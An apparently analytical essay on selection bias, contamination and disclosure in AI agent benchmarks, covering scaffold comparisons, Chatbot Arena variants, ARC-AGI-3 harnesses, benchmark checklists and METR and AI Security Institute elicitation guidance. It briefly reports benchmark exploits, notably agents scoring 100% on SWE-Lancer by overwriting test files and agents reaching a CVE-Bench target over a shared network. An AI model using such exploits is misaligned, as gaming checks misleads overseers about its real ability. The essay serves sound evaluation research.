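Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared scaffolds on a much larger scale, with 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks at a cost of about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for the task with a general one that used the same prompts and tools everywhere. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task set of software repairs. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, the specialised scaffold would win 9 or more of 12 about 7% of the time, and 11 or more about 0.3% of the time. The comparisons share tasks, and some share a model, so the evidence is weaker than these odds imply, but luck is still an unlikely explanation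 for the software result. Most of the scores came from single runs because repeats would have cost too much.

A specialised scaffold may do better because its author understood that kind of work, in which case the advantage will carry over to new tasks. It may also do better because the author adjusted it to the test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues say the CORE-Bench scaffold's prompts direct the model specifically to the benchmark's reproduction tasks. This fits either explanation, and readers can't tell which applies without knowing which tasks the author used while writing the scaffold.

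A third explanation for some scaffold gaps is that the grader never ran. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, the general scaffold trailed tool-calling by 13 points on the leaderboard across nine models. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grading program, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. The general agent often sent the customer a closing message and stopped, so the grader didn't run and the leaderboard recorded a failure. The grader ran on 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for tool-calling. When Liu replayed the recorded actions through the benchmark's own reward function, the general scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the pooled gap closed.

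Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. On tasks that require a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. But Liu applied the same rule to both scaffolds, so the original comparison was unfair whether or not the rule is a good one. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error and marked the affected rows as lower bounds, but did not change the archived scores.

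Disclosing every variant tried would not have exposed this fault, because it lay outside the agent. Liu proposes that leaderboards publish the share of attempts that reached the grader. He also cites a companion study of coding agents, in which switching scaffolds changed the results on as many tasks as rerunning the same scaffold did. Where that holds, an evaluator who picks the best of several competent scaffolds is largely picking a lucky run.

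### Test tasks among the worked examples

Kapoor and colleagues had first tested the airline tasks with τ-bench's official few-shot agent, which loads its worked examples from a file in the benchmark's repository. After spending about $1,000 on these runs, they searched the logs with Docent, a program that uses language models to find specified behaviour in transcripts, and discovered that the file contained tasks from the test set. They withdrew every score from that scaffold and called the accuracy figures meaningless.

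It is unclear how much the overlap raised the scores. Liu later compared the withdrawn few-shot scores with the tool-calling scores on the 41 tasks that involve the database. Of the nine models with both scores, five did better with few-shot and four did better with tool-calling, and the few-shot average was about two points higher. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with few-shot and 29% with tool-calling, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% and 38%. The two scaffolds differ in other ways, so the overlap may have raised every model's few-shot score while a weakness elsewhere in that scaffold hid the gain. To isolate the effect, one could run the few-shot scaffold twice, once with the original examples and once with examples from outside the test set.

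This case exposes a gap in the usual disclosure of tuning data. Kapoor and colleagues used the official agent unchanged. They could have truthfully stated that they tuned nothing on the test tasks and froze the scaffold before the first run, and their scores would still have been contaminated. A useful disclosure would therefore also have to cover the examples in the prompt and whatever the evaluator knows about the origins of borrowed code. Evaluators often know little about those origins, so they have reason to compare the prompt with the test tasks before running anything.

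The few-shot row in the earlier table comes from retail tasks, and the overlapping file was for airline tasks. Zhang and colleagues still advise caution with that row. Their figure of 0.267 comes from comparing tool-calling with react, so it does not depend on the few-shot examples.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-known case of undisclosed selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chat models. Members of the public enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead wins roughly 64% of the time. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and found that some companies were testing several unreleased models at once. They counted 27 anonymous variants from Meta in the month before it released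 Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for vision. Google had 10. A company could publish only the rating of the model it chose to release.

To measure this effect, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the language model developer Cohere, submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

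LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it enters several variants and publishes the best. The intervals extend about 21 points either side of each score, which corresponds to a standard error of nearly 11. Two identical entries would therefore differ by 12 points on average, and the higher one would score about 6 points above its true rating. The best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points above it. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so some of it was probably real.

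LMArena put the effect lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. More votes reduce noise, so this estimate is compatible with the calculation above. LMArena also rejected a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because the claim came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. The objection is fair, and the preprint also reports the simulation's results inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another.

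The two sides also disagree about the policy. According to Singh and colleagues, only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that it had published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any company could submit as many models as its capacity allowed. It also argued that helping companies find their best model is a proper use of a leaderboard. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and publish only the winner.

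LMArena's strongest argument is that selection bias fades after release. New votes keep arriving for the published model, and because those votes played no part in choosing it, they gradually bring the rating back to its true level. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In effect, this is a disclosure rule based on the number of variants tested, with the fresh votes serving as a held-out test.

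An agent benchmark with a fixed list of tasks has no such supply of fresh data. If a developer runs 27 scaffolds on 50 tasks and publishes the best score, that score stays biased. The same mechanism applies to agents, but the Arena results shouldn't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because public votes between chat answers and an agent's success at a task have different kinds of noise. The problem is worse for agents in one respect, because outsiders can't count the variants a developer tests privately on public tasks. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because the Arena had shown them to the public.

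### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

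The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the combinations of game and reasoning level solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

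These results show that scores depend on the scaffold, but they are not evidence that anyone tuned an agent on the test games. The Provider Adapter's features are general. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports which settings ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considered legitimate in July, after OpenAI had published a similar result for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every paying developer can use. He said such settings still make comparisons between companies uneven, but he could accept that if reports gave the settings and the cost clearly.

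The benchmark did influence the choice of settings in a looser sense. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says Sol's low scores had puzzled it and presents retained reasoning and condensed conversations as the remedy. The Decoder gives Sol's scores as 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings. That is nearly a fivefold increase, so "tripled" probably refers to a different baseline. Choosing between a few general settings could add a little selection bias, but nothing close to an increase this large. By the calculation in the previous section, even the best of 100 equally good configurations on 50 tasks would gain only about 17 points. The increase also has a plain explanation, since the official harness had been discarding Sol's reasoning after every action.

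Sol's first score is therefore better read as under-elicitation, and the final configuration is the most important thing to disclose. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if they came from one test, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledged that its own launch coverage had done the same.

### When a program does the searching

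An automatic search is easier to study than a manual one because an experimenter can repeat it and score every result on tasks not used in the search. Hu and Tang studied an automatic search for text-classification instructions this way. The gains carried over to new tasks when the search started from a crude instruction, but not when it started from a competent one and had few items for selection.

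The agent experiments above are consistent with that pattern. Preserving a model's reasoning between moves fixes a serious fault, so there is reason to expect a gain on new games too. Tool-calling and act differ by at most one task, so any gain from choosing the higher-scoring one may be luck. This is an inference from studies with different designs, and none of the scaffold comparisons tested it by choosing a scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

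ARC Prize's Kaggle contest comes closer to such a test, since competitors develop agents on public games and receive their scores on hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a prize-winning entry whose author had warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score. The entry's best run used a profile that switched off all the agent's additional components. This is one competitor's experience, without paired scores, and the best run is itself a selected one, but it suggests that components that look useful during development can fail to help on hidden games.

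A full experiment would run the starting and final scaffolds several times on both the tuning set and a held-out set. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building customer-service agents, would suit this because it has 53 released tasks and another 53 that its developers intend to keep private. But with sets this small, if each task is passed or failed and an agent solves about 40%, its scores on the two sets have to differ by about 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An experimenter could detect smaller gaps only by averaging over many independent scaffold searches.

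### Estimating the bias in one published score

Suppose an evaluator reports that GPT-4o scored 67% on the 15 retail tasks of τ-bench with the tool-calling scaffold. If she chose that scaffold beforehand, the score has no selection bias. If she ran all four scaffolds and reported only the highest score, the bias could be around 7 points, assuming that the scaffolds are equally good and estimating the noise from the single rerun. An experiment can show how much bias a procedure tends to produce, but readers can apply that result only if they know which procedure the evaluator followed.

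Comparisons of published scaffolds leave out the versions that evaluators tried and abandoned. They also cover only some combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the data from the leaderboard Kapoor and colleagues started had grown to 29,923 attempts with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations were missing because agent evaluations are expensive. Most models have no measured spread between scaffolds to compare with a published score.

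The number of variants tested is not enough to show how much selection affected a score. Singh and colleagues knew that Meta had tested 27 models on the main leaderboard, but they never saw those models' final ratings. They had to rely on a simulation and two small experiments with Cohere's models, and could not work out how much, if anything, choosing among the 27 had added to the rating Meta published.

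## Checklists for agent benchmarks and papers, and how papers score against them

The 2019 NeurIPS checklist covered part of an author's search for hyperparameters. Evaluators search for an agent's prompt, tools and memory handling in much the same way, but recent checklists for agents mostly don't include similar items.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for agent benchmarks and scores ten of them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) lists fields that describe an agent run and checks published papers for them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database of evaluation results that shows which details are missing. Of these four efforts, only PREP-Eval, the pre-registration protocol from Carro and colleagues,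 starts before the evaluator has any results.

| Checklist | Number of variants tried | Tasks used for tuning | Freeze before the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist of 2019 | Partly: range considered, selection method, number of evaluation runs | Partly: division into training, validation and test data | No |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues | No | No, though a private test set earns a point | Only for the benchmark's environment |
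| PREP-Eval, Carro and colleagues | No separate step, but evaluators document changes after pilot tests | Suggestion to separate development tests from final ones in advance | Partly: a registered plan, which evaluators may change if they document it |
| Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues | Left to linked records such as preregistrations | Partly: a group of items on splits and hold-outs | Left to linked records |
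| Audit fields, Moghadasi and Ghaderi | No | No, only the subset tested | No |

### A checklist for benchmark builders

Zhu and colleagues base their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent solved the task. The checklist has one part for each condition and a third on reporting. To write it, they went through model releases by eight large developers between January 2024 and March 2025 and studied 17 agent benchmarks that the developers had used or that had won awards. They then scored ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied.

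Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. An agent that does nothing succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than the 35% achieved by an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent can score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files. KernelBench, where models write programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points.

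By comparison, picking the best of 20 equally good configurations on 50 tasks adds about 13 points to the score. Benchmark builders with limited time are probably right to fix the grader before worrying about how other people tune their agents.

Still, a faulty grader makes tuning more harmful. Suppose an evaluator searches for the prompt with the highest score on τ-bench's airline tasks. The search may keep a prompt that makes the agent refuse more requests, because that prompt will do well on every task that an idle agent passes. Held-out tasks, the usual defence against selection bias, would not expose the problem if they had the same fault, because scores would rise on them too without the agent being any better.

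### What the reporting items cover

If the checklist had a rule about tuning, it would probably be among the 13 reporting items, R.1 to R.13. The counts in the right-hand column below are based on the item-by-item scores that Zhu and colleagues published.

| Reporting item | Benchmarks that satisfied it, of ten |
|---|---|
| R.1 At least partly open source | 10 |
| R.2 Open evaluation code | 9 |
| R.3 Measures against contamination, such as a private test set | 3 |
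| R.4 Measures or plans to update tasks, to avoid overfitting | 1 |
| R.5 Relation between the ability of interest and the measure | 10 |
| R.6 Whether the benchmark evaluates a model or an agent framework | 10 |
| R.7 Steps to prevent, find and correct flaws | 8 |
| R.8 Discussion of the impact of unavoidable flaws | 6 |
| R.9 Quantitative analysis of that impact | 3 |
| R.10 Statistical significance, such as confidence intervals | 1 |
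| R.11 Guidance on interpreting results despite flaws | 2 |
| R.12 Results of non-AI baselines, such as human experts | 6 |
| R.13 Results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing | 1 |

The totals run from 4 points for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, to 12 for MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle contests. Some points depend more on the assessors' opinion of a benchmark than on its reporting. The assessors gave Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the points for discussing and quantifying unavoidable flaws because they found no such flaws. Zhu and colleagues write that 80% of the benchmarks fail to acknowledge weaknesses, although six of the ten received the point for discussing the impact of flaws. The 80% may refer to the eight benchmarks that lack guidance on interpretation.

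The contamination item comes closest to a rule about tuning data. Three benchmarks satisfied it. SWE-Lancer and BIRD, a set of database questions, used private test sets, and MLE-bench included experiments that measure contamination and plagiarism. Developers can still submit repeatedly to a private test set, and the checklist has no item on the number of submissions. The one-page form of the checklist, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, words the item to cover measures "at the time of benchmark release", so a benchmark's builder can satisfy it before anyone has tested an agent.

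All ten benchmarks earned the point for stating what they evaluate. Cybench, SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench and MLE-bench earned it by stating that they evaluate both the model and the agent framework. That describes the benchmark clearly enough, but when a new agent scores higher on one of them, a reader still can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from work on the scaffold.

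Zhu and colleagues also wrote a sample report for BIRD that satisfies all 13 checklist items. It includes links to the data and code, a private test set, an estimate that 11.65% of the reference answers are wrong, and confidence intervals that allow for those errors. It also gives scores for a human expert (92.96%) and a do-nothing agent (0%). It does not cover how anyone chose the prompts for the models in its results. The imaginary evaluator who tried ten configurations on 50 tasks and reported 48% could publish that score on a benchmark that satisfies all 13 items without violating any of them, because the items apply to benchmark builders and don't limit how other evaluators tune their agents.

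It includes a freeze of the environment in which the agent works, but not of the agent itself, which can change at any time. Builders should freeze the setup when they release the benchmark and avoid live websites, because changes to those sites can break tasks, as happened with OSWorld's browser tasks.

Another item even encourages builders to learn from test runs by checking pilot results for oddities, such as agents that fail easy tasks or succeed only on hard ones. Zhu and colleagues found a fault in CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications, in a similar way. Agents consistently passed the test for one kind of attack because they could reach the target server directly over a shared network. Closing that route lowered their success rates by 10%. This is a good way to repair a benchmark. However, many builders also publish scores for a baseline agent, and a builder who improves that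 agent's prompt while reading the pilot runs has tuned it on the test tasks. Researchers who later compare their own agents with that baseline would want to know this, but no item requires the builder to disclose it.

### Hold-out sets that match the claim

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which Sayash Kapoor, one of the checklist's authors, co-wrote, had proposed a stricter rule, under which the hold-out set should match the generality that the developer claims for her agent. If she claims only that it handles refund requests at one shop, unseen refund requests are enough. If she claims that it can use any website, the hold-out set has to contain websites that she never worked on. Kapoor and his co-authors surveyed existing agent benchmarks and found that many lacked a suitable hold-out set.

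One of their examples was an agent for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of several kinds of website. The agent's developers had written rules for specific kinds of task, such as how to build the address of a user's profile page. Such a rule can help with every WebArena task involving a profile, but it is useless on a site that builds its addresses differently. Randomly dividing WebArena's tasks into a tuning set and a test set would not reveal this weakness, because both sets would use the same sites. The formula for selection bias wouldn't account for it either, because it assumes a fair sample of tasks.

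Hold-out sets were still uncommon a year later among the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues scored. Two had a private test set, and WebArena did not earn the point for having one. Only MLE-bench had a plan to keep adding tasks, using new Kaggle contests. The checklist is more lenient than the 2024 proposal because a private test set earns the point however broad the claims people base on it.

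### Registering a plan before the test

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases. The evaluator registers her plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase, before she collects any data. Pilot tests come after registration, so she has to document any changes they lead her to make.

If the evaluator with 50 command-line tasks had registered her first configuration and made all her later changes during pilot tests, her record of changes would give readers most of her search history. However, the phases don't include a separate step for counting variants.

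But she could also treat tuning as a step before the evaluation, and register her plan only after settling on the tenth configuration. She could then follow the plan exactly, report no departures and never mention the other nine. Carro and colleagues discuss a related trick, registering a study that is already finished. They expect public registration to discourage it, because outside reviewers may require changes to the plan, and even minor changes are awkward once the study is over. Public registration would do little about earlier tuning, because an evaluator with a well-tuned agent could accept a reviewer's changes and run the agent again.

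The protocol would catch more of this if evaluators had to register before they first ran the agent on any test task. Carro and colleagues come close to such a rule. They suggest that organisations that evaluate a system repeatedly could specify in advance which tests will check progress during development and which are for the final model. That would separate the tuning set from the test set, but it is optional. Their list of identifying details for an AI system includes its name, version, architecture and parameter count, and whether it has been fine-tuned. The list omits the scaffold, so an evaluator of agents would have to think of adding it.

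There is no evidence yet on how well the protocol works in practice. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five existing studies, to which they apply it after the fact, and one hypothetical case. None of these can show whether evaluators who register a plan disclose more of their tuning or report lower scores. Carro and colleagues consider the protocol a poor fit for very short timelines, purely exploratory work and well-established routine evaluations, and they doubt that it covers everything a large laboratory has to do for a frontier model. Reading transcripts to find out why an agent failed is exploratory work, so evaluators may well decide that the protocol doesn't apply to the stage where most of the tuning happens.

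But it is more specific than its predecessors. Carro and colleagues note that several earlier proposals recommended pre-registration but gave few details on how to do it. Their examples include STREAM (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports.

### A database with an empty field for the plan

Reuel and colleagues derived their framework from 52 papers on evaluation practice, from which two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations. They sorted these into five stages, from design to publication. The framework has groups of items on preregistration, splits and hold-outs, pilots, and adaptations during a run, so researchers could use it to report much of a search history.

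Little of that made it into the database. Reuel and colleagues restricted its fields to details that are likely to appear in published reports. They rely on linked records, such as preregistrations, for commitments made before a run, pilot runs and changes along the way. They worried that evaluators would ignore a form full of fields for things nobody publishes, as has happened with earlier forms. That concern is reasonable, but restricting the fields also preserves existing reporting practice. The database shows omissions by marking fields as missing, so it can't show that a search history was omitted if there is no field for it.

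The database has a field for a link to a preregistration, which is supposed to hold the missing information, but the field was filled in for 0.0% of records. This is weak evidence about how often evaluators write plans, because the field is new and few people have had a reason to fill it in.

The other fields were mostly empty too. The database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues checked each combination of model, benchmark and metric for the minimum details needed to repeat the test, and 96.5% lacked at least one. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum output length from 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, the minimum details also include the scaffold, an evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The plan and the limits were missing from every result.

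Reuel and colleagues attribute these gaps to the public record and argue that any platform with the same sources would have them. But their figures measure only what reached the database in structured form, and evaluators may have disclosed more elsewhere. The database gets its results from converters for common evaluation programs, copied leaderboards and volunteers, so it can easily miss a temperature setting reported in a paper's appendix. Moghadasi and Ghaderi read papers directly and found at least some of the sampling settings in seven of eight agent papers. The two samples are very different, but the contrast suggests that the database overstates how much evaluators leave out.

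The database had results from both the model's developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' results included none of the basic settings, and the third parties' included 16.6% of them. This difference also calls for caution, because third parties may be more likely to use the programs for which converters exist.

Readers have few ways to check a score. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second result that could have helped them spot a lucky score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

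Some of these differences are probably noise, since the 5% threshold ignores sampling variance, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. If an unchanged agent with a true success rate of 40% is run twice on the same 50 tasks, and its two scores are correlated at 0.75, they will differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time. The rest of the disagreement could come from different scaffolds, amounts of tuning or benchmark versions, but too many settings are missing to tell which.

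### Twelve papers scored on what their authors ran

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository, they still didn't know which score to cite. One report had used the official scaffold and the other its own, and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

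They decided to find out how much of the necessary information benchmark papers usually contain. Their list has five fields:

- Benchmark identity covers the version, the subset of tasks and the grader.
- Harness specification covers the scaffold's version, the system prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and an exact identifier for the environment.
- Inference settings include the model, the sampling method, the date, the number of attempts per task and how the authors combined them.
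- Cost covers tokens, tool calls, time and money.
- The failure breakdown is a count of failures by type.

Each field gets 0 if the information is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is disclosed. The overall score is the average of the fields that apply. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static ones, such as sets of exam questions or short programming exercises.

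| Field | Mean of eight agent papers | Mean of four static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers score lower than the static papers because of the fields for cost, benchmark identity and failure breakdown. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field also lowers the agent papers' scores, since static papers don't have to describe a scaffold. But the agent papers scored slightly higher on that field than their average across all fields, and without it their mean would fall to 0.36.

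The cost scores are not entirely consistent. The paper on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training. The SWE-bench paper reported training time for its own model but got zero because it omitted the cost of running the tests. If MBPP had also received zero, the static mean would have been 0.59. The scores for inference settings show a similar inconsistency. The written rules require the sampling method and the number of attempts per task. The SWE-bench paper gives both and got 0.5, while the paper on AgentBench, a collection of eight environments, leaves the number of attempts implicit and got 1. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the AgentBench score as borderline.

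A single auditor did all the scoring in one pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the field scores. Changing one field of an agent paper by half a point changes that paper's overall score by 0.1, which is half the total for a paper that scored 0.20. It changes the mean of all eight by only about 0.01, so a few such changes would not close the gap between the two groups. The scores of individual papers are much less certain, especially for OSWorld and MLE-bench, because the auditor could not get a readable version of either paper and relied on the abstract and the repository.

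MLE-bench scored 0.30 in this audit but 12 out of 13 for reporting on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The missing text may explain part of the difference, but the two lists also measure different things. A paper can fully describe a benchmark's purpose, flaws and baselines without recording the exact environment in which the agent ran. WebArena scored only 6 out of 13 on the checklist but 0.50 in the audit, the second-highest score among the agent papers.

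The choice of papers also limits what the audit can show about tuning. All twelve papers introduced a benchmark, and other people do most of the work of raising a benchmark's scores later. The SWE-bench paper got zero on the scaffold field because it tested models without one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a 2025 paper about an agent for SWE-bench would do better on that field, but they didn't score any such papers.

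### Records of what was run and what was tried

Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their fields so that a reader could work out "what was actually run". The item closest to a search history is the rule for combining attempts, such as picking the best of several with a checking program, but this covers only repeated attempts within one configuration. The evaluator who reported 48% could fill in all five fields and earn a perfect 1.0 without mentioning the nine configurations she had discarded.

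The newer checklist omits agent tuning because it treats hyperparameter searches as part of training, which the older machine-learning checklist covers, and its own fields cover testing of the finished model. Agent tuning happens after training and before the reported run, so an author could comply with both checklists without disclosing it.

Their software could nevertheless record much of it. They found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and concluded that automatic logging would improve disclosure more than stricter peer review. They therefore wrote short patches that make two open-source agent programs save a file at the end of every run. The file has fields for the scaffold's version, the tools, the step limit, the date, the cost and the score. It includes the system prompt only as a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text changes.

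If the evaluator had installed such a patch before her first run, she would have at least ten files, including one for each configuration she discarded. Publishing them all would show how many configurations she ran and how each scored, and readers could use the hashes to count the different prompts without seeing their text. The files would still be less useful than a log with a score for every task, because they contain only totals for each type of failure.

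Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that leaderboards accept one such file with each score. To obtain a search history, a leaderboard would have to require the files from every run on its tasks and trust developers to submit all of them. Where the test tasks are private and the organisers run the agents themselves, they could keep the files and count the runs without having to trust developers.

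## Guidance from METR, safety institutes and regulators

Several organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have written guidance on how to tune agents. METR published guidelines in March 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute published a protocol in July 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* followed in July 2026. All three organisations want evaluators to keep tuning tasks separate from test tasks. They differ on whether evaluators may repair an agent after it fails on a test task, and on who should see the record of what evaluators tried.

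### METR's procedure

METR wants a test score to reflect what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it at least a command line, room to reason in writing and some way to manage long tasks. If she has several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds, she should use the one that scores highest. She can run them all, or run a few and justify her choice, for example by showing that those versions did best on a relevant benchmark. METR doesn't specify which tasks to use for this comparison, and its list of what to report doesn't include the number of versions.

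Next she runs the agent on a tuning set, which METR calls a dev set, and sorts the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the tuning set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on nearly any task | The agent waits for approval from a human who isn't there | Fix or patch every one | Fix or patch every one |
| Real: no obvious fix | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
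| Trade-off: a fix that helps here may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch them | Leave it, unless she had decided to patch that kind |

She repeats this until she has dealt with all the spurious failures and has either addressed every major type of failure or addressed the top five and seen new types appear. Then she runs the test set. If a spurious failure occurs in the test set, she may fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The last option is generous, because the agent might still have failed later in the task.

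METR always counts bugs as spurious failures, but faults in the model's habits are harder to classify. For such a fault to count as spurious, METR proposes that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it, that GPT-4 should be able to learn to recognise examples, and that it should recur in mostly the same direction. If a browsing tool fails to display part of one web page, METR treats this as a weakness of the agent rather than a bug, because special code for a single page could easily be overfitting.

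The evaluator then checks whether the agent scores much higher on the tuning set than on the test set. A large gap may mean that she has overfitted the agent, in which case she should ideally also test a version fitted less closely. This check needs many tasks. With 35 tuning tasks, 12 test tasks and a true success rate of 40%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 30 points. Choosing the best of 20 equal, independent configurations on 35 tasks would inflate the tuning score by about 15 points, and she would usually miss that inflation. METR also suggests comparing the types of failure on the two sets, which could be more informative with so few tasks.

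Most of the other safeguards protect against a score that is too low. METR treats a significant drop in the score from reruns and exclusions as evidence of gaming. An evaluator who suspects that a success was spurious may change the task and rerun it only if the code has a clear bug or people now find the task significantly easier than before. METR explains that evaluators could otherwise game the result by declaring many successes spurious. A developer whose model might cross a danger threshold has an incentive to lower the score, but a developer selling a coding agent has an incentive to raise it, which these rules would do little to prevent.

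At the end, the evaluator reads every test run that scored below the maximum and describes why the agent failed. She lists the warning signs and how she addressed them. She also attests that she knows of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically, and that any safety margin covers the gains further work might bring. She doesn't have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works. Ideally, another team would later try to improve on her result.

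METR suggests that a third party could read the test transcripts to review how the evaluator handled failures. The reviewer would check that every run counted as a failure has a summary and an acceptable reason for leaving the failure unfixed. One such reason is that the failure never appeared on the tuning set, and another is that the evaluator tried to fix it there without success. The reviewer couldn't confirm either reason from test transcripts and would also need a record of the tuning. The review would also miss repairs that went too far, because it covers only the runs that remained failures, not those the evaluator turned into successes.

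When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure respond differently when an evaluator tries to fix them. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### Negative results for colleagues

The AI Security Institute wrote its protocol to make elicitation experiments more consistent across its teams. Researchers begin by establishing a baseline, the configuration they will measure any improvement against. They choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They also have to avoid data leakage, in which information about the test tasks gets into the tuning, as happened with the τ-bench scaffold whose worked examples included test tasks.

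Researchers at the AI Security Institute report negative results as well as positive ones, in a common format. If someone finds that having three copies of a model criticise each other doesn't help on cyber tasks, the next team can read that and try something else. Such reports contain much of the history of which variants were tried, but the institute collects them for what it calls internal knowledge sharing, to avoid duplicated effort and improve its methods.

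The protocol also encourages a large search, in which researchers find and fix egregious failures, choose suitable tools, and try every prompt technique that could raise a model's performance. Each technique adds at least one configuration, so the more thoroughly researchers search, the more they need tasks they did not use in the search. For the more intuitive parts of the work, the institute relies on evolving norms and a working group instead of fixed rules.

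Recording how much effort went into an agent also helps readers judge which attackers its score applies to. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different attackers could do with a model, because attackers vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A 40% score from an agent's first plain prompt is evidence of what an amateur could do, while the same score after 20 configurations and an expert's help applies to a better-equipped attacker. Readers who see only the final configuration can judge how hard it would be to run, but they can't tell how much work it took to find.

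### Three sets of tasks and a log of every change

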